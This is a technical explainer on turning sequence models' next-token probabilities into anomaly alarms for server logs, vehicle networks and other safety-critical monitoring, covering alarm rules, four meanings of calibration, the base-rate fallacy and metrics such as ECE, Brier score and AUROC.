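# Token probabilities as alarms: the calibration of sequence models used for anomaly detection in safety-critical monitoring

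## How a sequence model's predictions become an alarm

Anomaly detection is the search for records that depart from a system's usual behaviour, such as an unfamiliar run of lines in a server log or a late message between two control units in a car. Engineers have traditionally done this with hand-written rules and fixed limits on single measurements. A newer method uses a sequence model, a neural network that learns from past records to predict the next item in a series. The language models behind chatbots are sequence models. The model assigns a probability to every event that could come next, and a monitor raises an alarm when the event that occurs had a low probability.

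The method appeals to operators of safety-critical equipment because it needs few or no examples of faults. Faults are rare, someone has to find and label them, and a new one may not resemble any earlier one, whereas records of normal operation accumulate automatically. But the model outputs the probability of an event, and the operator wants to know whether something has broken. How well a low probability indicates a fault depends on how it was produced and how the monitor uses it.

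### From a record to a surprisal

A sequence model works with tokens, which are discrete items from a fixed vocabulary, so the raw records must first be split into tokens. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017), which brought next-event prediction with a neural network to server logs, uses coarse tokens. It turns the line "Took 10 seconds to build instance" into the template "Took * seconds to build instance" and treats the whole template as one token. One of its logs, from the Hadoop distributed file system (HDFS), has only 29 templates. *X-SPUR* (Kim and Jeong, 2026), which detects intrusions on a car's internal Ethernet network, uses much finer tokens. It writes out the fields of each data packet as text and splits that text into pieces from a vocabulary of 16,000.

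The way a log is divided into tokens limits which anomalies the model can detect. When each message is reduced to a template, a build that takes 600 seconds produces the same token as one that takes 10, which is why DeepLog has a separate model for the numbers.

Given the tokens so far, the network computes one real number for each entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

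$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With three possible tokens and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Apart from rounding, they sum to one. They cover only the tokens in the vocabulary, so an event type that first appears after training has no probability, and the designer has to decide how the detector handles it. DeepLog treats every such event as an anomaly, which Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, identify as a source of many false alarms.

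When the next token arrives, the monitor looks up the probability that the model had given to it and takes the negative logarithm. The result is the token's surprisal:

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, one with probability 0.01 has 4.6, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.9. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and logarithms conveniently turn that product into a sum. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the mean surprisal of the tokens in the training records, so the alarm score is the same quantity calculated on different data.

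### Rules for raising the alarm

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the surprisal of a single token exceeds a limit. With a limit of 6.9 nats, the alarm sounds whenever the model gave the observed token a probability below about one in a thousand.

Many systems score a stretch of tokens instead, either one log entry or a window that slides along the record. The common score is perplexity, the exponential of the mean surprisal over the stretch. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* works this way: *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) computes the perplexity of each log entry in the light of earlier entries and calls the entry an attack if the value exceeds a threshold. Since the exponential only ever rises, a limit on perplexity and the matching limit on mean surprisal flag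 exactly the same windows. (Usage varies a little. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) the word also covers a single token, whose perplexity is simply one divided by its probability.)

DeepLog uses a top-k rule, which raises an alarm if the observed token is not among the k most likely. This allows for several normal continuations. For example, after a connection attempt, a log may show either "Waiting for * to respond" or "Connected to *". But the rule depends only on the token's rank, not its probability. With k = 9, a token ranked second passes even if its probability was 0.001 because the most likely token had nearly all the rest. A token ranked tenth triggers an alarm even if its probability was 0.05 and nineteen other tokens were just as likely.

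How a monitor combines the scores in a window matters as much as the choice of score. Take an invented log from a pump controller, with invented probabilities:

| Event | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Start requested | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Inlet valve open | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Pump running | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Pressure sensor lost | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| Pump running | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The window containing the lost sensor has a mean surprisal of 1.34 nats and a perplexity of 3.8. In a second window, a technician is working through a menu and nothing is wrong. The order of the steps is hard to guess, so the five events have probabilities of 0.20, 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. Their mean surprisal is 1.44 nats and their perplexity is 4.2. Because the harmless window has the higher average, any limit low enough to catch the lost sensor also flags the technician. The maximum surprisal separates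 the two windows easily, at 6.21 nats for the lost sensor and 1.61 for the technician. The average is even less useful in longer windows. If the lost sensor occurs among 99 events of probability 0.90, the mean is 0.17 nats, compared with 0.11 without it.

Kim and Jeong found this problem in real traffic. One of the attacks they examine is a flood of forged messages, identifiable by a destination port that never occurs in normal traffic. That field reaches a surprisal of about 12 nats, a probability of roughly one in 160,000, while the headers around it look ordinary. They therefore average only the most surprising 3% or 5% of the tokens in a window, which is seven or twelve tokens when the window is full. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar method for speech models, taking the highest perplexity found in any short stretch of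 the recording.

Averaging scores over time sometimes works better than taking the maximum. Another attack in the same data injects valid video frames into the stream. It disturbs a few fields that are already hard to predict in normal traffic, so no single window stands out. Kim and Jeong found that unsmoothed scores missed 97% of these windows, whereas a moving average over 63 neighbouring windows cut the misses to 16%. (They used the test labels to help choose the alarm threshold, so the absolute figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, but both come from the same percentile.) Something close to the maximum suits brief, sharp faults, while an average over time suits faint, persistent ones. A designer who does not know which kind to expect has to guess or use both methods.

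### Two detectors, two meanings of probability

The detectors described so far are likelihood detectors, which learn to predict sequences and flag events to which they gave low probability. The other common design is the supervised detector, which learns from examples that people have labelled and outputs a verdict, "normal" or "anomalous", with a confidence. In *A Novel GPT-Based Framework for Anomaly Detection in System Logs*, Yin, Zhang and Li (2025) built one from GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They replaced next-token prediction with a classification layer and trained the model on labelled sequences from a sample of 3,000 HDFS logs, 88 of which were anomalous. Their detector uses the same raw material and general type of network as DeepLog, but it outputs a verdict with a confidence instead of probabilities for the next event.

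A likelihood detector outputs the probability of an event given the events before it. A value of 0.001 means that the event should follow about once in a thousand such situations, which is a reason to raise the alarm. For a supervised detector, 0.001 may instead be the probability that the record is anomalous, which is a reason not to raise it. Subtracting either number from 1 does not give the other. Calculating the probability of a fault from the probability of an event also requires knowing how often faults occur and how often they produce that event, and training on normal records provides neither. The detector in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) scores an employee's day by the mean surprisal of the activity log. The paper notes that a high score means the model predicted the text less well and does not, by definition, mean malicious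 intent.

Generative models can write their verdict as text. LLaMA Guard, a language model that checks text for unsafe content, flags it by writing "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories of harm, such as S1 and S3. Each token in the answer has a probability, which is tempting to read as confidence. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) compares three ways of doing so. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and, after writing "unsafe", gives S1 a probability of 0.9.

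- The conditional reading takes the probability of the code at the moment of writing, 0.9.
- The joint reading multiplies along the whole answer, which gives 0.54.
- The marginal reading adds up every answer in which S1 appears. If the model might also write S3 first (probability 0.1) and then S1 (0.8), that route contributes another 0.048, and the total is about 0.59.

With LLaMA Guard 3 on a synthetic test set, the marginal reading ranked texts best of the three ways to compute confidence in the verdict, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 against 0.78 for the other two. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen violating text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether nine in ten texts with a confidence of 0.9 are violations. Such a system does output token probabilities, but the token is a verdict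 about the input, not an event in the monitored system, so the probabilities have to be judged like those of a supervised detector.

### From server logs to vehicles

DeepLog is a likelihood detector in nearly pure form. It trains only on normal log entries, takes the last ten templates as context, and accepts the nine most likely continuations. A session counts as abnormal if even one of its events falls outside them, which makes the rule a cousin of the maximum. On the HDFS log, after training on fewer than 1% of the normal sessions, it wrongly flagged 833 of 553,366 normal sessions and missed 619 of 15,200 abnormal ones. That gives an F-measure of 96%. (The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm.)

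The HDFS log is an easy case, with few templates and stable patterns. The log of Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer, is harder because its event types change over time. Du and colleagues report that DeepLog had a false-alarm rate of 40.1% on this log after training on the first 1% of it. The rate fell to 1.7% when a simulated user reported each false alarm and the model updated itself. Le and Zhang later tested DeepLog on the same log in one-hour windows. Its F-measure was 0.927 when the windows were shuffled before the split into training and test data, which let the model train on events later than those it was tested on. When all the training data came before the test data, as in real monitoring, the F-measure was 0.426 and more than half of the normal windows set off an alarm.

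In *Quantifying surprise in clinical care*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) have since applied the same idea to electronic health records. They score events against everything else in a patient's stay, so they can flag a value that a fixed rule would pass as normal. They show that the flagged events help predict how patients fare, but an event can be informative in this way without meaning that something has gone wrong.

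*Good Enough to Learn* (Bogdan, Cazacu and Vasilie, 2025), from Porsche Engineering Romania, applies the approach to the traffic between a car's electronic control units, the small computers that run its subsystems. After every software update, engineers have to test whether messages still arrive on time. The existing rule-based checker produced unreliable labels, so a plain supervised detector trained on them would have learned the checker's mistakes.

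The tokenizer has a vocabulary of 408 tokens and splits numbers digit by digit, including the time since the last message of the same type. One message takes about 50 tokens. The main model has 400 million parameters and uses the architecture of Qwen2, an open language model from Alibaba, but it started from random weights because messages between control units look nothing like English. It trained on about 8 billion tokens of these messages, recorded from vehicles. The data contained anomalies, some of them unidentified, so there is a risk that the model learned to assign high probability to some faults. With this tokenizer and a context of 4,096 tokens, the model reached a next-token accuracy of 98.3% and a perplexity of 1.04 after this stage, which means it gave the typical token a probability of about 0.96. A larger version with 1.3 billion parameters did slightly better, with an accuracy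 of 98.6% and a perplexity of 1.03.

A second round of training used the labels after all. Its loss function is

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} - \alpha H, \qquad H = -\sum_i a_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for tokens that the old checker had marked as anomalous and 0 for all others, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The paper calls $H$ an entropy regularizer and intends it to make the model less certain at known anomalies, in the hope that similar but unmarked anomalies will follow suit. Strictly, $H$ is not an entropy. Entropy averages the surprisal of all the tokens that could have come, and this formula adds up the surprisal of those that did. The effect may also be gentler than the description suggests. A marked token enters the loss once with a plus sign and once, at half weight, with a minus sign. If both terms use the same scale, training still rewards the model for predicting the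 anomaly, only half as strongly as for other tokens.

Either way, labels affect the probabilities, so the finished system is no longer a pure likelihood detector. A low probability can mean that the traffic was rare, or that it resembled traffic the checker had marked.

Bogdan and colleagues tried a top-k rule and a perplexity threshold for detection, and kept the threshold because top-k found fewer of the labelled anomalies. The threshold is fixed at 1.5, and a filter keeps only runs of three consecutive lines, which removes isolated spikes. Line by line, recall was 60% and precision 90%. By region, where one hit in a group of consecutive anomalies is enough, both were 81%. These figures measure agreement with the unreliable checker. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that true performance may be higher, since some apparent false alarms could be real faults. It could also be lower, because the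 figures leave out faults that both the checker and the model missed. The system runs offline on recordings from test vehicles, and no driver or braking system acts on its output.

The study never compares the model's probabilities with the frequencies of the tokens, so it does not measure calibration. The model's low perplexity does not show that its probabilities for rare tokens are accurate, and an alarm depends on those tokens. If the model gave one token in ten thousand a probability ten times too small, the mean surprisal would rise by only about 0.0002 nats and perplexity would still round to 1.04. The second round of training makes good calibration harder to achieve, because its purpose is to lower the probability of tokens that do occur in the traffic. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, so an engineer cannot tell from the threshold of 1.5 how many alarms to expect in an hour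 of normal driving.

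## What it means for an alarm score to be calibrated

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. For alarm scores, calibration can mean at least four things, because a monitor involves several probabilities and each has to be compared with a different frequency. A monitor's scores can be accurate enough for an engineer to estimate how many alarms to expect in an hour of normal driving, but useless to a mechanic who wants to know whether a particular alarm means a broken part.

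### Four properties with one name

Next-token calibration is agreement between the probabilities that a sequence model gives to next tokens and the frequencies with which those tokens occur. Let $q$ be the full list of probabilities that the model outputs at some moment, with one entry $q_v$ for each token $v$. The model has next-token calibration if, for every list and every token,

$$P(x_t = v \mid \text{the model outputs } q) = q_v$$

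In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) calls this multiclass calibration and distinguishes it from two weaker versions. Class-wise calibration checks the probability of each token separately. Top-label calibration, the version researchers use most, checks only the probability of the most likely token.

Top-label calibration is almost useless for alarms. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, but the tokens occur with frequencies of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The top label is perfectly calibrated, yet a rule that raises an alarm when a token's probability is 0.01 or below fires nine times as often as the model's probabilities imply. Lane notes more generally that full calibration could matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action may depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences.

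Confidence calibration concerns verdicts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the detector's verdict, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. This property belongs to supervised detectors, since likelihood detectors attach no confidence to a verdict.

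A known false-alarm rate is a property of a score together with a threshold. If $S$ is the score and $\tau$ the threshold, then

$$P(S > \tau \mid \text{normal}) = \alpha$$

for a rate $\alpha$ that the designer can state in advance. Statisticians call $\alpha$ the type-I error rate, and *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection* (2025) is a recent attempt to control it when the reference data contain some outliers. *Merlion* (2021), a software library for time series, uses the word "calibration" for something close to this. It rescales anomaly scores to z-scores, so that a value beyond 3 in either direction should turn up about 0.27% of the time. Faults do not appear in the formula at all.

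The last property is the one that most people expect from an alarm, a calibrated fault probability. Surprisal has no upper limit, so a function $g$ must first convert the score to a number between 0 and 1. The result is calibrated if

$$P(\text{fault} \mid S = s) = g(s)$$

*Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues) is an early proposal for such a conversion. *Evaluating outlier probabilities* (Röchner, Marques and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this definition for outliers in general.

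All four properties describe groups of events. A single event either happens or does not, so nobody can check a probability of 0.7 against one outcome.

### From a calibrated model to a false-alarm rate

Even with perfect next-token calibration, a sequence model can produce very different false-alarm rates at the same alarm threshold. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever the observed token has a probability of 0.01 or below. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.995 and another 0.005, only the second can set off the alarm, and it occurs in 0.5% of normal events. If the model instead gives a hundred tokens a probability of 0.01 each, as might happen when the next field holds a counter, every one of them sets off the alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 100%.

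In general, the false-alarm rate in a given situation is the total probability of all the tokens at or below the limit:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \sum_{v \,:\, q_v \le \tau} q_v$$

Here $\tau$ is a limit on probability, and it caps each term in the sum but not the number of terms. The rate for a whole log therefore depends on how often each situation arises. If the system spends 1% of its time in situation B and the rest in situation A, 1.5% of normal events raise an alarm. If a change of operating mode takes that share to 10%, the rate rises to 10.5%, although neither the model nor the limit has changed. (Tail mass, the total probability of all tokens rated no more likely than the one that occurred, is 0.005 for the rare token in A and 1 for every token in B, so a limit on tail mass avoids this failure.)

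Next-token calibration puts an upper bound on the share of normal events that raise an alarm. Each token that would raise one has a probability below the alarm limit, so their total probability cannot exceed the limit multiplied by the vocabulary size. With a limit of one in a thousand and the 29 templates of the HDFS log, at most about 3% of normal events can raise an alarm. With the 408 tokens that the Porsche engineers used for vehicle messages, the bound is 41%. With a vocabulary of 16,000, the bound exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

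An engineer can measure a model's false-alarm rate by running it on held-out normal records and counting the alarms, even if its next-token probabilities are badly calibrated.

### From a false-alarm rate to a fault probability

Suppose a system produces 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are faults, and its monitor detects 90% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The 99,990 normal events produce about 100 false alarms and the faults produce 9 true ones, so only 9 of about 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real. An operator who takes the false-alarm rate to mean that each alarm is 99.9% likely to be real has confused the chance that a normal event raises an alarm with the chance that an alarm came from a normal event.

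This mistake is the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what it means for monitors of computer systems. The calculation is Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{fault})\,P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{fault})\,P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{fault}) + P(\text{normal})\,P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{normal})}$$

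With detection held at 90% and 100,000 events a day, the result moves as follows:

| Real faults a day | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

The three rows with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could describe the same monitor with the same threshold at three sites, yet an alarm is about fifty times as likely to be real at the site where faults are most common as at the site where they are rarest. No formula that takes only the score as input can give the right fault probability at all three. Detecting more of the faults would also do little to make alarms more reliable. If the monitor in the first row detected every fault, the share of its alarms that are real would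 rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

Axelsson's own, harsher example assumes 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. He found that with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector misses nothing. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate must be about one in 100,000. The anomaly detectors whose published results he reviewed had rates at least ten times higher. The same arithmetic applies to any detector, although the ones he reviewed are long obsolete.

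Axelsson acknowledged that his base rates were assumptions. He also assumed that an intrusion affects a single event, which fits a quick attack better than an impostor who leaves traces for hours. Many equipment faults also leave long traces. A failing sensor, for example, disturbs hundreds of events, which gives the monitor many chances to catch it. Counting per incident instead of per event can therefore give a more favorable result, provided that the designer also groups the false alarms.

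Low precision wastes operators' attention. Axelsson cites research on power stations and paper mills suggesting that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies in response.

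It is tempting to skip the base rate and compute a fault probability from the scores alone. Gaussian scaling does this by fitting a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to all the scores and converting each score $s$ to

$$g(s) = \max\left(0,\ \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

where erf, the error function, gives the share of a normal distribution that lies within a certain distance of its mean. A score two standard deviations above the mean gets a value of 0.95. Now suppose that a log contains no faults and its scores follow the curve exactly. About 2.3% of events lie beyond that point, and each would have a "fault probability" above 0.95 when the true figure is zero. The number measures how unusual the score is, which is information about false alarms.

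When outliers are present, the error can go the other way. Röchner, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores*, explain that high scores raise both the mean and the standard deviation, which lowers the values the formula gives to real outliers. On one benchmark, every score above the mean received a probability below the actual share of outliers at that score. Fitting the curve with the median and a robust measure of spread improved the values for outliers there but slightly worsened those for normal records.

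Supervised detectors learn the base rate of their training set. Engineers often rebalance that set, because a detector can otherwise do well in training by calling everything normal. If 0.1% of events are faults and the training set contains equal numbers of faults and normal events, the detector would score an event with a true fault probability of 1% at about 91%, even if it learned everything else perfectly. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested two kinds of rebalancing on classifiers built from decision trees. Both worsened calibration on all five datasets, and a correction fitted afterwards repaired it. On the most imbalanced dataset, calibration worsened mainly because discarding normal examples had left only about 50 for training, rather than because of the distorted base rate.

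### Measuring calibration when faults are rare

Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort predictions into bins by probability and plot one point per bin, with the mean predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, all the points lie on the diagonal. When the horizontal axis shows confidence, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains. This omission is serious for a monitor because its predictions cluster in one corner of the diagram. With ten equal-width bins, token probabilities of 0.05 and 0.00005 fall in the same bin.

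Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within it. The weighting causes trouble when faults are rare. Consider an invented supervised detector that sees 100,000 events, 99.9% of them normal, and outputs the verdict "normal" every time:

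| Events | Number | Mean confidence in "normal" | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99,900 | 0.9999 | 100% |
| Faults | 100 | 0.99 | 0% |
| All | 100,000 | 0.9999 | 99.9% |

All the predictions fall in the top bin, between 0.9 and 1.0, where the mean confidence is 0.99989 and the accuracy is 0.999, so the ECE is 0.0009. On the faults alone, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.99. Finer bins would not help much, because only one event in a thousand is a fault, so faults can add at most 0.001 to the ECE.

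A detector can reach an ECE of exactly zero without looking at the data. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) uses the example of seven cats, two dogs and a toad. A model that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 is right seven times in ten, so its ECE is zero. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same objection to ECE.

Whether a detector counts as calibrated also depends on which probability is measured. Guo and colleagues measure confidence in the verdict. For detectors with two verdicts, researchers instead compare the probability of the positive class with the share of positives, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 verdicts, each with a confidence of 0.99. Of its 9,900 "normal" verdicts, 20 are wrong, and of its 100 "anomalous" verdicts, 80 are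 wrong. In total, 9,900 verdicts are right, exactly 99%, so confidence calibration is perfect. But only 20 of the 100 alarms are real, although each has a stated confidence of 99%.

The ECE estimate also changes with the number of bins, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows that at small sample sizes the estimate is more biased for well-calibrated models. Guo and colleagues suggest an alternative for high-risk uses, the maximum calibration error, which takes the largest gap in any bin instead of the average. But one wrong prediction can determine the result if it is the only prediction in its bin. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves the measure out because sparse bins and rare events make it unstable, and both are present in monitoring.

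The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted fault probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Log loss is cross-entropy applied to faults instead of tokens:

$$\text{LL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A fault with a predicted probability of one in a million adds almost 1 to the Brier sum and 13.8 nats to the log loss, and a predicted probability of zero makes the log loss infinite. Röchner and colleagues consider log loss less suitable for outliers because Gaussian scaling assigns some outliers a probability of zero. A safety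 engineer might see such a severe penalty for a missed fault as an advantage.

Averaging over all events still hides how badly a detector scores on faults. The detector in the table above has an overall Brier score of 0.00098, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible value. When the score is calculated separately for normal events and faults, as Röchner and colleagues recommend, it is almost 0 for normal events and 0.98 for faults.

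### Calibration and ranking

A detector ranks well if faults score higher than normal events, whatever the scores are. The standard measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random fault outscores a random normal event, with ties counting as half. The curve itself plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector from the table, which has two levels of confidence, illustrates how little this has to do with calibration. The comparison below sets it beside a constant detector that gives every event a fault probability of 0.001:

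| | Constant detector | Two-level detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fault probability given to normal events | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Fault probability given to faults | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Brier score | 0.00100 | 0.00098 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.0079 | 0.0047 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant detector is perfectly calibrated but gives faults and normal readings the same score. The two-level detector underestimates the probability of every fault by a factor of 100, yet it separates the classes perfectly. An operator who used it with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would miss every fault, but a threshold of 0.001 would catch them all with no false alarms.

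The constant detector and the two-level detector have nearly equal Brier scores. The score splits into a calibration term, which is the squared gap between predicted and observed frequencies, and a refinement term, which is zero when all events with the same predicted probability have the same outcome. The constant detector's whole score comes from the refinement term, while the two-level detector's comes from the calibration term. A correction fitted on labelled data could therefore repair the two-level detector but could not improve the constant one.

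Converting scores to probabilities need not change their ranking. Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng (2023) designed the conversion in *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* to preserve the order of the scores, and it did not affect detection performance on their benchmarks.

An alarm can also have a high AUROC and still be useless. If every fault in the earlier system, with 100,000 events and 10 faults a day, scores above 99% of normal events but below the remaining 1%, the AUROC is 0.99. Yet to catch even one fault, the operator has to accept about 1,000 false alarms a day. The extreme left of the ROC curve is the part that matters, so Axelsson judged detectors by whether they could reach 70% detection at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

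### Which property a monitor needs

An analyst who reads the twenty highest-scoring log windows every morning needs only good ranking near the top, not any of the four properties. The scores can be in any units.

A control room needs to know the false-alarm rate to plan its workload. If it can investigate 100 false alarms a day and the system produces 100,000 events a day, the rate must not exceed 0.1% per event. The designer has to state whether a rate is per event or per window. If events are independent and one improbable event is enough to flag a window, a rate of 0.1% per event becomes almost 10% per window of 100 events.

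Confidence calibration matters when a supervised detector hands doubtful cases to a person or another system, because the detector won't hand over a case it gets wrong with high confidence. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a car that relies more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic network that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor.

A machine that acts on alarms automatically needs a calibrated fault probability, because it has to weigh the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of not acting. Suppose that shutting down a pump prevents all the damage from a fault. If a missed fault does twenty times as much harm as a needless shutdown, shutting down is the better choice whenever the fault probability exceeds about 5%, so the 8% from the base-rate example is enough. If a missed fault does only five times as much harm, the threshold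 is about 17% and the pump should keep running, even though the false-alarm rate is 0.1% in both cases.

Next-token calibration is essential when a designer sets the alarm limit from the model's probabilities without counting alarms on held-out records. It also justifies reading a surprisal of 6.9 nats as "one in a thousand". Both uses depend on the probabilities of rare tokens.

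## How accurate next-token probabilities are, above all for rare events

Sequence models trained only to predict the next token tend to be well calibrated on average. There is much less evidence that they are well calibrated for tokens they give a probability of one in 10,000 or less, which are the ones that set off alarms. Training with log loss does little to correct errors in such small probabilities, and checking them takes more records than most operators have.

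### Why log loss leads to calibration on average

Suppose a model often gives a certain event a probability of 0.2, and the event follows only 10% of the time. Replacing every 0.2 with 0.1 would lower the model's log loss. In general, if the model states a probability $v$ and the event occurs with frequency $w$, the correction saves an average of

$$w\log\frac{w}{v} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-v}$$

nats per prediction. The saving is zero if $v$ equals $w$ and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.037 nats.

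*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output probabilities could lower its loss. A model can therefore be calibrated even if it is far from the best possible predictor, as long as training has left no improvement of this kind to make.

Some models, such as logistic regression, cannot make the corrections. If two equally common classes of record are spread evenly over a scale, one from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, the right probability is 0.5 where they overlap and 0 or 1 elsewhere. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-curve, so its probabilities are wrong almost everywhere, even though it minimises log loss. A deep network can represent the missing correction with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained network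 to have made it already. They describe this inference as heuristic, and they prove their theorems only for events with two outcomes.

Their main result for log loss also covers models that are only nearly optimal. If no gentle adjustment of the logits could cut the loss by more than 0.0002 nats, the calibration error, measured much like ECE but without bins, is at most 0.01. An error of that size hardly matters for a probability of 0.6, but it is a thousand times as large as a probability of one in 100,000.

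The training signal for rare events is weak. If an event occurs once in 100,000 times and the model rates it at one in a million, correcting this tenfold error lowers the log loss by 0.000014 nats per prediction. Correcting the twofold error in the first example reduces the loss by about 2,600 times as much. Log loss heavily penalizes a tiny probability only when the event happens fairly often. Rating a 10% event at one in a million adds more than one nat per prediction, so training soon removes that kind of mistake.

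The argument also depends on which data the loss is measured on. Training lowers the loss on the training records, but a model is calibrated in use only if nobody could easily lower its loss on new records. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that older image classifiers were overconfident because they fitted small datasets perfectly, and that large language models avoid this because they train on so much data. A monitor trained for many passes over a few weeks of logs may be more like the image classifiers. Its builders can reduce the risk of overconfidence by stopping training when the loss on held-out logs stops falling.

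### Models before and after post-training

A base model has had only next-token training, without the post-training that developers add to make a chatbot follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, cite earlier studies as evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are usually well calibrated. Their own experiments measured the calibration of whole answers instead. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are some version of "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. They ran over 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

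Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did no worse than the large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most controlled comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further on example answers, still with log loss, were better calibrated than a version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour answers that people preferred over answers they rejected. Nakkiran and colleagues group it with reinforcement learning because neither rewards the model for assigning true probabilities.

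Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, worsened calibration on the mathematics problems even in base models. These models became underconfident. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but made up well below 100% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that, because a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token to make an answer more or less likely. It can learn to do this only if it can already predict which answer its reasoning will reach. They tested this explanation by training small add-ons to predict a model's answers from the question alone. Configurations in which the add-on predicted well also tended to have low calibration error.

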